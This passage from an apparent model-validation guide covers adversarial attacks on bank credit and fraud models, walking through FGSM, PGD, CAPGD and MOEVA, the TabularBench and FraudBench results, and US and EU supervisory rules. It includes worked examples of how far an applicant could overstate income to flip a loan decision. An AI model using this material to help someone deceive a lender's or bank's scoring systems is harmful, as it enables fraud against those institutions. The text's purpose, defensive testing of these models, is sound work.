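where A is the amount borrowed, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. A loan of 12,000 dollars at 13.33% a year over 36 months costs 406 dollars a month. FGSM could lower the amount by 836 dollars and the instalment by 25, each a tenth of a standard deviation. This gives a loan of 11,164 dollars repaid at 381 dollars a month, but the formula requires 378. A lender's software could catch the error before the record reached the model.

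### What the customer fills in and what the model sees

Applicants fill in a form, and the lender's software turns the answers into the model's features. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy point out in *TabularBench* that customers usually do not know how this step works, and that it can add features they never entered. This makes some features hard to manipulate, but it also lets one false answer change several features at once.

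In Lending Club's data, for example, borrowers report their own annual income, while the debt-to-income ratio is calculated, according to the field definitions published by the R Project. Suppose the applicant in the loan example earns 64,000 dollars, the median, and spends 20% of it on debt payments. Overstating income by 6,164 dollars also lowers the ratio to 18.2%. Together, the two changes reduce the logit to 0.06 and the score to 0.515. The lender still declines, but an overstatement of about 9,100 dollars would be enough for approval. If the ratio stayed fixed, the applicant would need to overstate income by about 15,400 dollars.

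Niewzwaag and colleagues let their attacks change income and the debt-to-income ratio separately. An altered record can therefore show a lower ratio with the same income, which would require smaller debt payments. Revolving balance and utilisation are similarly linked, since paying off a tenth of the balance reduces utilisation by a tenth if the credit limit stays the same. A more realistic test would alter the application form, run the lender's own feature calculations, and score the result.

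### Four ways to enforce the rules

The easiest method is to run an ordinary attack and throw away the records that break a rule. But the attack may have used its whole perturbation budget on impossible changes when possible ones would also have worked. If few records survive, that may only mean the attack was badly designed.

A second method builds the rules into the loss. Constrained PGD, or CPGD, subtracts a penalty for each broken rule:

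L′(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, rule)

The penalty is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The attack then has to balance fooling the model against satisfying the rules, and the altered record may do neither.

The third method repairs the record after every step. If the attack changes the amount borrowed, the repair recalculates the instalment, so the next gradient step starts from a consistent record. FENCE, an attack first developed for network security, combines gradient steps with repairs. CAPGD adds repairs to CPGD. It also adds momentum and the step-halving rule from Auto-PGD, and it starts from both the original record and a random one.

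Repairs can push a record over the perturbation budget. In the instalment example, lowering the loan by 0.1 standard deviations requires lowering the instalment by 28 dollars, or 0.11 standard deviations. A validator should therefore check the size of the perturbation again after the last repair.

The fourth method, MOEVA, is an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients, like the one Ghamizi and colleagues ran on overdraft requests. It simultaneously selects for altered records that worsen the prediction, change less and break fewer rules. CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA on the records whose classification CAPGD failed to change. An attack counts as successful only if the altered record is misclassified, satisfies the rules and stays within the limit on the size of the change.

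Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on five kinds of neural network designed for tabular data, using 1.2 million Lending Club loans. They kept the 19 features that Lending Club controls fixed and required altered records to satisfy ten rules linking features. The table gives the percentage of charged-off loans that each network still identified.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD without repairs | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
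|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

CPGD did not fool any of the networks, so a validator who used it alone would have passed all five. Repairing the record at each step helped on every network, but it made almost no difference on two other datasets, one about phishing websites and the other about intensive-care patients. Neither CAPGD nor MOEVA was always the stronger attack. CAA runs CAPGD first because it took at most five seconds per network, while MOEVA took between 49 and 124 seconds.

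On network traffic data with 360 rules, CAPGD found no successful attacks. MOEVA reduced TabNet's detection rate to zero, VIME's to 40.8% and RLN's to 94.0%. Increasing the search from 100 to 1,000 rounds reduced VIME's and RLN's rates to zero as well.

These tests allowed changes up to an L2 distance of 0.5, which is large. If the researchers measured that distance after scaling each feature from 0 to 1, as their library's example code does, an attack could move a single feature by half its range. The results show that feasible attacks exist for most of the networks, but not that small lies would be enough to change the networks' output.

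### TabularBench

TabularBench uses CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including Lending Club. It covers ordinary training, adversarial training, and training with extra synthetic records.

Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. With standard training and no synthetic data, the five Lending Club networks identified between 66% and 70% of charged-off loans before the attack and between 0% and 54% after it. Across all the Lending Club models with standard training, the correlation between the two measures was 0.15, compared with 0.76 after adversarial training.

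The benchmark also shows that an attack that ignores the rules can make a network look robust when it isn't. Simonetto and colleagues count a record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, so the unconstrained attack left RLN's detection rate at 68.3%, the same as with no attack. The constrained attack reduced it to zero. The unconstrained attack had no effect on the other four standard networks either, so its results could not show that STG was the most robust of the five.

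Cutmix, a simple method of generating synthetic records, combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class. It gave the best robustness in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. No method was best in every combination, and more elaborate generative models often did worse than Cutmix.

One TabNet model in the detailed results identified 100% of charged-off loans under attack because it labelled every loan a default, and its overall accuracy was 20%. The benchmark attacks only charged-off loans, so any model that labels every loan a default gets a perfect score. Simonetto and colleagues leave such models out of their main comparisons. A validator who attacks only defaulted loans also needs to report how many good borrowers the model approves.

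### Budgets in money

Even when every record is feasible, equal steps in scaled units can require very different effort. For an applicant with the median card debt of 11,181 dollars, lowering utilisation by 2.4 points from 66% means paying off about 410 dollars. The same scaled step in income is 6,164 dollars, and adding that to the figure on a form costs nothing unless the lender asks for proof.

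Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the norm with the attacker's costs. Each change has a price, and the prices add up:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′) ≤ budget

Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, and changing a category can also have a price. For example, a fraudster who needs to switch from an Android phone to an iPhone has to get an iPhone. The cost of that switch is easy to estimate, even though the "distance" between the two phones is hard to define.

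In a second version, the budget depends on what the attack is worth. The attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost is at least some margin τ. If altering the record does not change the gain, this is the same as giving each record its own budget:

cost ≤ gain − τ

With a margin of zero, a fraudster would spend up to 200 dollars to get a 200-dollar payment through, and up to 2,000 dollars for a 2,000-dollar payment. Kireev and colleagues found that training a model to resist attacks within one fixed cost budget could make it less robust against attackers who care about profit, because the training gives every record equal weight.

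The attack works on trees as well as neural networks because it uses only the model's scores. At each step it makes the change that improves the score most per dollar. Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 0.65 and the bank blocks anything at 0.50 or above. A different card type costs 20 dollars and lowers the score by 0.10, while a different device costs 150 dollars and lowers it by 0.30. The attack changes the card first because it lowers the score more per dollar. That leaves the score at 0.55, so the attack changes the device too, for a total of 170 dollars. Changing only the device would have been enough, at 150 dollars. If the payment is worth 160 dollars, the search misses a profitable attack. Such misses seem to be rare in practice. On a large set of online payments, keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one gave the same success rate to the nearest percentage point.

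The main difficulty is estimating the costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound, since a model that resists an attacker with low costs will also resist one with higher costs. If the validator overestimates the costs, the test will miss attacks that are worth making. The researchers avoid features that depend on one another in their experiments, so a validator testing loan data would have to add rules such as the instalment formula.

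Kireev and colleagues disagree with the common requirement that an attack be hard to notice. If a bank accepts a payment altered from 200 to 2,000 dollars, it loses money however obvious the change is. In contrast, work by He and colleagues treats it as essential that altered records don't stand out. Their measures include how far a record moved from the original, how many features changed and how unusual the result looks. Which view fits depends on whether anyone reviews the records. If there is a risk of detection, Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the attacker's gain.

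### FraudBench

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the method of enforcing the rules changes the result. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because most columns are anonymous mixtures |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories; amounts and counts not negative |
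| LCLD, Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula; open accounts no more than total; valid loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories; ranges for amount, city population and location |

They attacked a neural network with two hidden layers, using ten steps of CAPGD and an L∞ budget of 0.1. The protocols differed only in how they handled the rules:

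- Protocol A ignores the rules.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then filters out the records that break a rule.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after each step. On Lending Club data it recalculates the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it sets the largest entry in each one-hot group to 1 and the rest to 0.
- Protocol C2 adds a mutability mask to C1.

A feasible flip is an altered record that obeys every rule and changes the model's decision. Zeng and colleagues also report PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real frauds or defaults, and recall is the share of frauds or defaults that the model flags. PR-AUC is more informative than AUC when frauds are rare. A random ranking has a PR-AUC of about the share of positive cases, which is 0.20 in the Lending Club data. Each cell gives the number of feasible flips,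 averaged over three runs, followed by PR-AUC.

| Dataset | PR-AUC with no attack | A: no rules | B: filtering | C1: repairs | C2: repairs and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 3.7; 0.105 | 3.7; 0.306 | 2,071.0; 0.105 | 2,832.3; 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0; 0.075 | 0; 0.433 | 93.7; 0.079 | 4.3; 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0; 0.005 | 0; 0.626 | 17.0; 0.440 | 13.0; 0.501 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0; 0.598 | 0; 0.598 | not run | not run |

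On Lending Club data, filtering left almost no successful attacks, while enforcing the rules during the attack produced 2,832.3, about a tenth of the test set. Only 73% of the flips under C1 were feasible, which puts its total at about 2,830, almost the same as under C2. The mask therefore increased the number of feasible flips by stopping the attack from changing features whose rules C1 did not repair, not by making the attack better at fooling the model.

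The PR-AUC of 0.105 is about the minimum possible. If a fifth of loans default, ranking every defaulter as safer than every good borrower gives about 0.11. Because the attack is untargeted, part of this damage may come from pushing good borrowers towards refusal. Flips also include changes in either direction, so the 2,832.3 may not all be bad loans that the model would now approve.

On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect, cutting feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relied mostly on features the attacker could not change. Whether an altered record is feasible is therefore a separate question from which features an attacker can change, and a validator should report results with and without the mask.

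In the IEEE-CIS and Sparkov tests, the budget of ε = 0.1 keeps the original category's value at 0.9 or above and every other category's at 0.1 or below, so the repair always restores the original category. Protocols C1 and C2 therefore never test what happens if a fraudster switches to another kind of card. Kireev and colleagues' attack on IEEE-CIS changes only categories (card type, email domain and device), so a bank cannot use the 4.3 flips to judge whether the model would resist it.

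### When the ranking of models changes

FraudBench also ran Square Attack, a score-based random search, on boosted trees and on an ensemble that averages the scores of a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. The table lists the models from highest to lowest PR-AUC.

| Dataset | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, trees 0.037 | Trees 0.548, ensemble 0.516, neural network 0.432 |
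| LCLD | Trees 0.179, ensemble 0.139, neural network 0.121 | Ensemble 0.367, trees 0.360, neural network 0.305 |
| Sparkov | Trees 0.109, ensemble 0.074, neural network 0.003 | Trees 0.678, neural network 0.625, ensemble 0.507 |
| CCFD | Trees 0.774, ensemble 0.728, neural network 0.651 | No change |

The models' ranking reversed completely on IEEE-CIS, and the ensemble replaced the trees at the top on Lending Club data. A bank could therefore choose a different model depending on the protocol.

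But Protocol B's ranking is probably a poor measure of robustness. According to Zeng and colleagues, filtering removes infeasible records before scoring. Yet in the CAPGD test on IEEE-CIS, every altered record was infeasible, so filtering should have left nothing to score. The reported PR-AUC was instead the same as with no attack, so the software seems to have put the original records back. Under Square Attack, the neural network's filtered scores on the three datasets with rules were also within 0.003 of its scores with no attack. Protocol B may therefore rank the models mainly by their performance on unaltered records. On Lending Club data it ranked the ensemble first, although the study lists 2,836 flips for the ensemble and only 290 for the trees.

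A bank wants to know how the models compare when the attack respects the rules from the start, and neither ranking shows this. FraudBench ran Protocols C1 and C2 only with CAPGD, which needs gradients, so it has no such result for the tree-based models.

It did use C2 to compare defences for the neural network. Clipping inputs more than three standard deviations from the mean left PR-AUC on Lending Club data at 0.105, which is expected because the attack moves features by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Adversarial training raised PR-AUC to 0.316.

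Three runs are too few to measure the attack's effect where fraud is rarest. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about ten frauds in the CCFD test set. The PR-AUC of 0.598 under attack had a standard deviation of 0.262 between runs, so the drop from 0.683 could easily be chance. They did not run CAA or MOEVA, which might have found more feasible changes that flip the model's prediction. They describe ε = 0.1 as a stress test in scaled units and do not estimate what the changes would cost an attacker. They recommend adding budgets based on money and profit.

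## How a validator runs the test in a bank

The main US guidance on validating bank models does not mention adversarial attacks. A validator who wants to run one has to decide which models to attack, how much to change the inputs and what result would count as a problem.

### What supervisors ask for

The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) on April 17, 2026. It divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness covers a model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

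The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, including credit scorecards, boosted trees and fraud-detection networks. According to the OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

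The 2011 guidance it replaced, SR 11-7, came much closer to describing an adversarial test. In its copy of that guidance, the OCC (2011) advised banks to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's output, and warned that an unexpectedly large effect can indicate an unstable model. It also recommended trying extreme values and changing several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions. FGSM is a version of this test that uses the gradient to choose the combination of changes. The new guidance drops all of this advice. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) had also called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model. A validator can still justify an adversarial test, because validation still includes assessing a model's reliability and limitations.

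OCC examiners also have a newer document, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the agency's new term for AI. This November framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to the April guidance. One of its principles is still useful here: the strength of a bank's controls could depend on the consequences of failure or misuse, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The framework creates no new requirements for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

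The OCC and the FDIC have also said they will focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners are therefore likely to give more weight to a finding expressed in dollars than to a fall in AUC.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities, including, where appropriate, through measures against adversarial examples. It sets no test, perturbation size or pass mark, and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It is also unclear whether a loan applicant who overstates their income is an unauthorised third party, since the lender invites applicants to enter the figure.

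Credit scoring counts as high-risk under the Act, but the duties for systems that assess creditworthiness will not apply until December 2, 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments postponing the duties for high-risk systems took effect on July 27, 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to the lack of finished technical standards and guidelines.

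A system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*. Systems that look for money laundering usually aren't either, unless the bank also intends to use them to assess creditworthiness. A European bank may therefore have a legal duty to protect its loan model from adversarial examples but not its card-fraud model, which criminals are more likely to attack.

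### Choosing a model and an attacker

The April guidance ranks models by materiality, which combines a model's purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A validator planning an adversarial test should also ask whether someone outside the bank can change the inputs and profit from the result. A model that calculates capital from the bank's own ledgers may be highly material but have no inputs that outsiders can change, so a small online lending product that relies on stated income may deserve the test first.

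The validator then writes the threat model, before running anything, so that the results cannot influence it. These two are invented examples:

| | Loan application | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An applicant who is likely to default | A thief with stolen card details |
| Goal | Approval | A payment that the bank does not block |
| Knowledge | General advice about what lenders look for | Which earlier payments went through |
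| Can change | Stated income, loan purpose, amount requested | Amount, time, shop, device |
| Cannot change | Credit bureau data | The cardholder's past spending |
| Attempts | A few per lender | Dozens, across many cards |
| Success | A score on the right side of the cut-off and no request for documents | A score on the right side of the cut-off |

Neither attacker has the model's weights, so the validator should record any white-box result as a worst case.

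### A working copy of the deployed model

The validator needs a copy of the model used on customers and of every step that processes the data before it reaches the model, including scaling, caps on extreme values, the treatment of missing entries and any features the software calculates. To check the copy, the validator can run 1,000 past applications through it and compare the results with the scores the bank recorded at the time. The validator needs to explain any difference before starting the attack. Testing on a copy also keeps thousands of fake applications out of the bank's live systems.

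Including the feature calculations changes the gradient. For the earlier applicant with an income of 64,000 dollars and a debt-to-income ratio of 20%, the same weights and standard deviations as before mean that each extra dollar of stated income changes the logit by

−0.8 / 61,638 − (0.6 / 18.0) × (20 / 64,000)

An extra 1,000 dollars lowers the logit by 0.013 through income (the first term) and by 0.010 through the ratio (the second term).

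The OCC suggested in 2011 that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for vendor models. To run an adversarial test on one, the validator should ask the vendor for a test version with no query limit and record a refusal as a limitation.

Choosing the test records is harder for loans than for card payments because a bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. The validator can use past loans that the old model approved, some of which the new model would decline, but the old model will already have removed many of the worst applicants. Alternatively, the validator can attack recently declined applications and count how many decisions flip, but not how many of the new loans would go bad.

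### Budgets in business units

The validator sets each limit in the units that customers use and converts it for the attack:

εᵢ = largest plausible change to feature *i* / standard deviation of feature *i*

After scaling, a limit of 3,000 dollars on the change in income becomes an ε of 0.049, and a limit of 12,000 dollars becomes 0.195. Each feature has its own ε, which is zero if the feature is held fixed.

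The bank's own files are the best evidence for setting these budgets. Where the bank has both customers' stated incomes and their payslips, the validator can see how large overstatements usually are. Good budgets to test are a typical overstatement, an unusually large one, and one well beyond any in the files. Testing several budgets also shows whether the damage rises steadily or jumps at some point. A jump deserves investigation even if few applicants would overstate their income by that much.

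The bank should also agree on the largest acceptable loss before it sees any results. Neither US guidance nor Article 15 gives a figure, and a bad result is easier to explain away without a limit agreed in advance.

### Noise first, then the attacks

The validator starts with the test that takes the least work, which is to add small random changes to the model's inputs and check how much its predictions move. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend this test. In their example, a small change in a customer's credit score or income should not lead to a dramatically different loan decision. They also suggest changing things that should not matter, such as the formatting of an application, and checking that the output stays the same.

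Validators run these tests to find models that have learned meaningless quirks of their training data. Sudjianto and Zhang list overfitting, outliers and decision trees that fit the training data too closely among the causes of sensitivity to noise, and adversarial training as one of several remedies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would class most of this testing under natural robustness, which concerns ordinary changes in the data, and it treats robustness against deliberate attacks separately.

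An invented portfolio shows how different the two can be. Of 10,000 past loans, 2,000 defaulted. The score is the estimated probability of default, and the lender declines anyone who scores 0.25 or above. The logits of the scores are normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.89 for defaulters and −1.89 for good borrowers. The model is well calibrated, so a quarter of applicants with a score of 0.25 default. Using this model, the lender declines 1,168 of the defaulters and approves the other 832.

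Overstating income by 6,164 dollars, a tenth of a standard deviation, lowered the logit by 0.14 for the applicant who earned 64,000 dollars. Suppose it does the same for every applicant. In the noise test, each applicant's income moves up or down by a random amount within that limit. The model then approves 28 defaulters it had declined and declines 27 it had approved, so the lender makes only one more bad loan. If every defaulter instead overstates income by the full 6,164 dollars, the model approves 110 it had declined and declines none it had approved.

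The validator hardly needs a gradient to find those 110, because with only one figure to falsify, entering the largest allowed value gives the same answer. Gradients become useful when an attacker can change many features and the best combination isn't obvious. The usual order is:

1. Score the unaltered records.
2. Add random noise within the budget, many times per record.
3. Run FGSM.
4. Run PGD, and add steps and random starts until the result stops changing.
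5. Run a black-box attack on the same copy, using only its scores.

Running them in this order exposes the signs of a weak attack described earlier, and the validator should fix any such fault before reporting a result. For a tree model, an attack on the splits replaces steps 3 and 4. In the final result, the validator counts a record as vulnerable if any run succeeded on it.

Next, the validator discards any altered application that is not feasible, exceeds the budget, or would fail the bank's other controls. For example, if the bank asks for payslips whenever stated income is far above the average for the applicant's job, some of the flips will disappear. Showing a sample of the remaining applications to an underwriter is also worthwhile, because the underwriter may notice something that the written rules miss.

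Few banks publish their validation reports, so it is hard to tell from the research literature how often they run such attacks. One published example, the study by Ghamizi and colleagues of the overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas, did not use FGSM.

### Measuring the damage

The attack success rate is the broadest measure:

attack success rate = correct decisions that a feasible change makes wrong / all correct decisions before the attack

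If the attack targets only defaulters, the denominator is the number of defaulters the model correctly declined. In the example, the rate is 110 / 1,168, or 9.4%. The rate rises steadily with the size of the overstatement, from 4.6% at 3,000 dollars to 17.7% at 12,000 dollars.

The flip rate uses every declined applicant, whatever their outcome:

flip rate = declined applicants whose altered record gets approval / all declined applicants

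The model declines 2,892 applicants, of whom 1,724 would have repaid. If all 2,892 overstate their income, the model approves 419 of them, a flip rate of 14.5%. Of those 419, 309 would repay and 110 would default.

As a formula, AUC is

AUC = (1 / (n_D · n_G)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = sⱼ) ]

Here *i* runs over the n_D defaulters, *j* runs over the n_G good borrowers, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To compute AUC under attack, the validator replaces only the scores of the altered records.

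The result depends heavily on whose records the validator alters. Applicants who would get the loan anyway have no reason to lie, and those far below the cut-off would be rejected even if they lied. The last column of this table therefore shows the result when the validator alters only the 110 records where the lie turns a rejection into an approval.

| | No attack | Random noise | Every defaulter overstates income | Only the 110 overstate income |
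|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.758 |
| Declined defaulters who get approved | 0 | 28 | 110 | 110 |
| Approved defaulters who get declined | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, AUC falls by only 0.002 although nearly a tenth of the declined defaulters now get loans. The portfolio has 2,000 × 8,000 = 16 million pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower. Each of the 110 defaulters drops below about 330 good borrowers in the ranking, which changes the order of about 36,000 pairs, or 0.2%. AUC weights every pair equally, but the lender's loss depends on which borrowers cross the approval cutoff.

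For fraud models, the validator would normally use PR-AUC instead:

PR-AUC = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall among the *k* highest-scoring payments. It gives most weight to the top of the ranking, where a bank blocks payments, but it is still an average over many possible cut-offs. A validator should report the number of missed frauds at the bank's actual cut-off beside it.

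Calibration error measures whether the scores still mean what they claim to mean. The validator sorts records into bands by score and compares each band's average score with its default rate:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | average score in band *b* − default rate in band *b* |

Before the attack, 452 approved applicants in the example have scores between 0.225 and 0.25, and 107 of them (24%) default. The 110 altered records all land in this band, because a successful lie moves a logit by only 0.14, which cannot take it far past the cut-off. They raise the band's default rate to 39%. The calibration error across all approved loans is only 1.2 percentage points, so the validator should look at the bands separately. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend calibration plots for this, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome.

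Money is the measure that managers can weigh against other risks:

expected loss = q · Σ [ pᵢ · Lᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) · Gᵢ ]

The sum is over the flipped applicants. Here *q* is the share of them who would attempt the lie, pᵢ is the probability of default estimated from the original record, Lᵢ is the loss if the borrower defaults, and Gᵢ is the profit if they repay. Where the outcome is known, pᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment.

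Suppose a default costs the lender 6,000 dollars and a good loan earns 2,000. These figures are consistent with a cut-off at a 25% chance of default, where the expected loss and the expected profit are both 1,500 dollars. Of the 419 declined applicants who could get approved by lying, 110 would default. If only those 110 lie, the lender loses 660,000 dollars. If all 419 lie, the 309 good borrowers earn the lender 618,000 dollars, which reduces the net loss to 42,000. Applicants just past the cut-off are nearly worth lending to, so approving a random selection of them loses the lender little money. The danger is that people who expect to default are more willing to lie, which an attack on the model cannot measure. The validator has to estimate *q* and the mix of liars from confirmed cases of misstated income, or report a range.

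All these figures need a margin of error. With 110 flips among 1,168 defaulters, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 11%. A fraud test with five flips among 50 frauds has a similar rate, 10%, but an interval from 4% to 21%.

Grouping the flips by type of customer can show where they are concentrated. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend splitting a model's ordinary errors this way, and the same method works for attacks. If most of the flips are among self-employed applicants, whose income is harder to check, the bank can respond without changing the model for everyone else.

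### Comparing with a challenger

A success rate of 9.4% is hard to interpret on its own. Validators usually compare it with the success rate on a challenger, an alternative model that does the same job. Natural choices are a plain logistic regression and the original model without the feature that is easiest to falsify.

To compare the current model fairly with a challenger, the validator attacks each one separately. Records altered to fool the current model may not fool the challenger, which would then look more robust than it is. Both models should also approve the same number of applicants, since a stricter cut-off changes how many defaulters are close enough to it for an attack to flip the decision.

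Suppose the challenger ignores stated income and has an AUC of 0.740 instead of 0.760. Overstating income then achieves nothing. But if the challenger approves as many honest applicants as the current model, 885 of them default instead of 832. Replacing 53 good loans with 53 bad ones costs the lender 53 × (6,000 + 2,000) = 424,000 dollars. Under the current model, the lender loses 660,000 dollars if all 110 defaulters who could get a loan by lying do so. The challenger is the better choice only if more than about 64% of them lie. Most lenders would probably keep the current model and check more incomes.

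The OCC warned in 2011 that a good match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort. The warning also applies to adversarial tests, because two models that depend on the same unverified figure can be equally vulnerable to attack.

### Findings, limits and retests

The validator's report should include the model version, the threat model, the budgets, the attack settings, the random seeds and the altered records, so that someone else can repeat the test. It should list the attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded. The bank should store the altered records securely because they show how to cheat its model.

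If the loss is above the agreed limit, the bank can retrain or replace the model, or restrict how it uses the scores. The Federal Reserve mentions limits on use and closer monitoring for models that go live before validation is complete, and the same measures suit a model with a known weakness. In the example, every applicant who gets approved by a lie of 6,164 dollars or less scores between 0.225 and 0.25. The lender can catch these 110 liars by asking for payslips from the 562 approved applicants in that band, about 8% of approvals. At 50 dollars a check, that costs 28,100 dollars. A larger lie would produce a score outside the band, so the bank should base the band's width on the largest budget it considers plausible.

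The validator should repeat the test whenever the bank retrains the model, adds a data source or changes how it calculates a feature. The validator should also repeat it when the bank moves the cut-off, even if the model stays the same, because small input changes could then alter the decision for a different group of applicants. Relaxing the checks on income is another reason to retest, since it makes income easier to misstate and the earlier test may have treated it as fixed.

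Monitoring can show that people have started to game the model. Defaults are a slow signal, because a loan may take a year or more to go bad. The number of applications just on the approved side of the cut-off is a much faster one. In the example, it rises from 452 to 562, an increase of almost a quarter, as soon as the 110 submit their applications.

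## Measured effects on credit and fraud models

Banks rarely publish the results of adversarial tests, so most measurements come from researchers who attack models built on public loan and payment data. Their results range from a modest fall in AUC to a near-total loss of accuracy. Much of this variation comes from how each researcher set up the attack.

### A small network under FGSM and PGD

Baviskar attacked a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, trained on an unnamed credit-default dataset. The attack used ε = 0.05 standard deviations, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. An optional projection step keeps features within valid ranges and freezes fields such as date of birth, but it does not enforce rules that link several features.

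| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Expected loss (notional units) | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |

Baviskar describes the fall in AUC under PGD as a relative decline of about 10.6%. That understates the damage, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not zero. The network's advantage over random guessing in ranking borrowers fell by a third.

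However, part of the fall in AUC comes from good borrowers, because the attack was untargeted. If the logits of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the attack moved both groups equally, an attack by the defaulters alone would have lowered AUC only to about 0.70.

FGSM and PGD gave almost the same AUC, but PGD raised the Brier score by twice as much as FGSM did. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss such a difference. The difference suggests that the loss is not close to linear within the perturbation budget. If it were, PGD, which had enough steps to cross the whole budget, would have produced nearly the same records and scores as FGSM. A validator who stopped at FGSM because the AUCs matched would have underestimated the damage to calibration. The match is also not evidence for or against gradient masking, since both attacks use the same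 gradients.

Expected loss, which rose by about 5%, is the model's forecast of losses and can rise without the lender losing any more money. Baviskar calculates it by multiplying each borrower's predicted probability of default by the size of the loan and the share lost on default, then adding up the results.

For example, a lender might make five loans of 10,000 dollars each and lose half of any loan that defaults. Four borrowers repay, each with a predicted default probability of 0.15, and one with a probability of 0.40 defaults. The forecast loss is 5,000 dollars, which equals the actual loss. An untargeted attack might move the good borrowers to 0.18 and the defaulter to 0.35, raising the forecast to 5,350 dollars while the actual loss stays at 5,000. If only the defaulter had altered a record, the forecast would have fallen to 4,750 dollars, so dishonest applicants would make this measure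 look better.

Baviskar also gives approximate AUCs under PGD of 0.712 at ε = 0.01 and 0.56 at ε = 0.10. The AUC falls fairly evenly, by 0.014 to 0.023 for each 0.01 increase in ε, though Baviskar describes a sharp collapse.

The claim that explanations shift before AUC falls is based on SHAP values, which divide a model's score among its input features. Baviskar reports that attacked records have different SHAP values from the originals, and that the difference is larger under PGD than under FGSM, but gives no figures. To show that explanations shift first, the study would need a perturbation budget at which SHAP values change and AUC doesn't, but AUC had already fallen by 0.023 at the smallest budget tested.

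Using this as a warning in live operation would be harder still, because the bank sees only the record the applicant submitted and has no unaltered version to compare it with. In *Explaining to defend*, Straus, Andreev and colleagues propose a defence based on SHAP explanations for credit models in peer-to-peer lending.

Adversarial training raised AUC by about 0.008 both with and without the attack, so the attack still lowered AUC by 0.077. But it reduced the calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03. Baviskar reports that the 95% intervals for AUC before and after the attack do not overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test records. The intervals don't account for how the result might vary with another network or another lender's customers.

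### Calm and stressed markets

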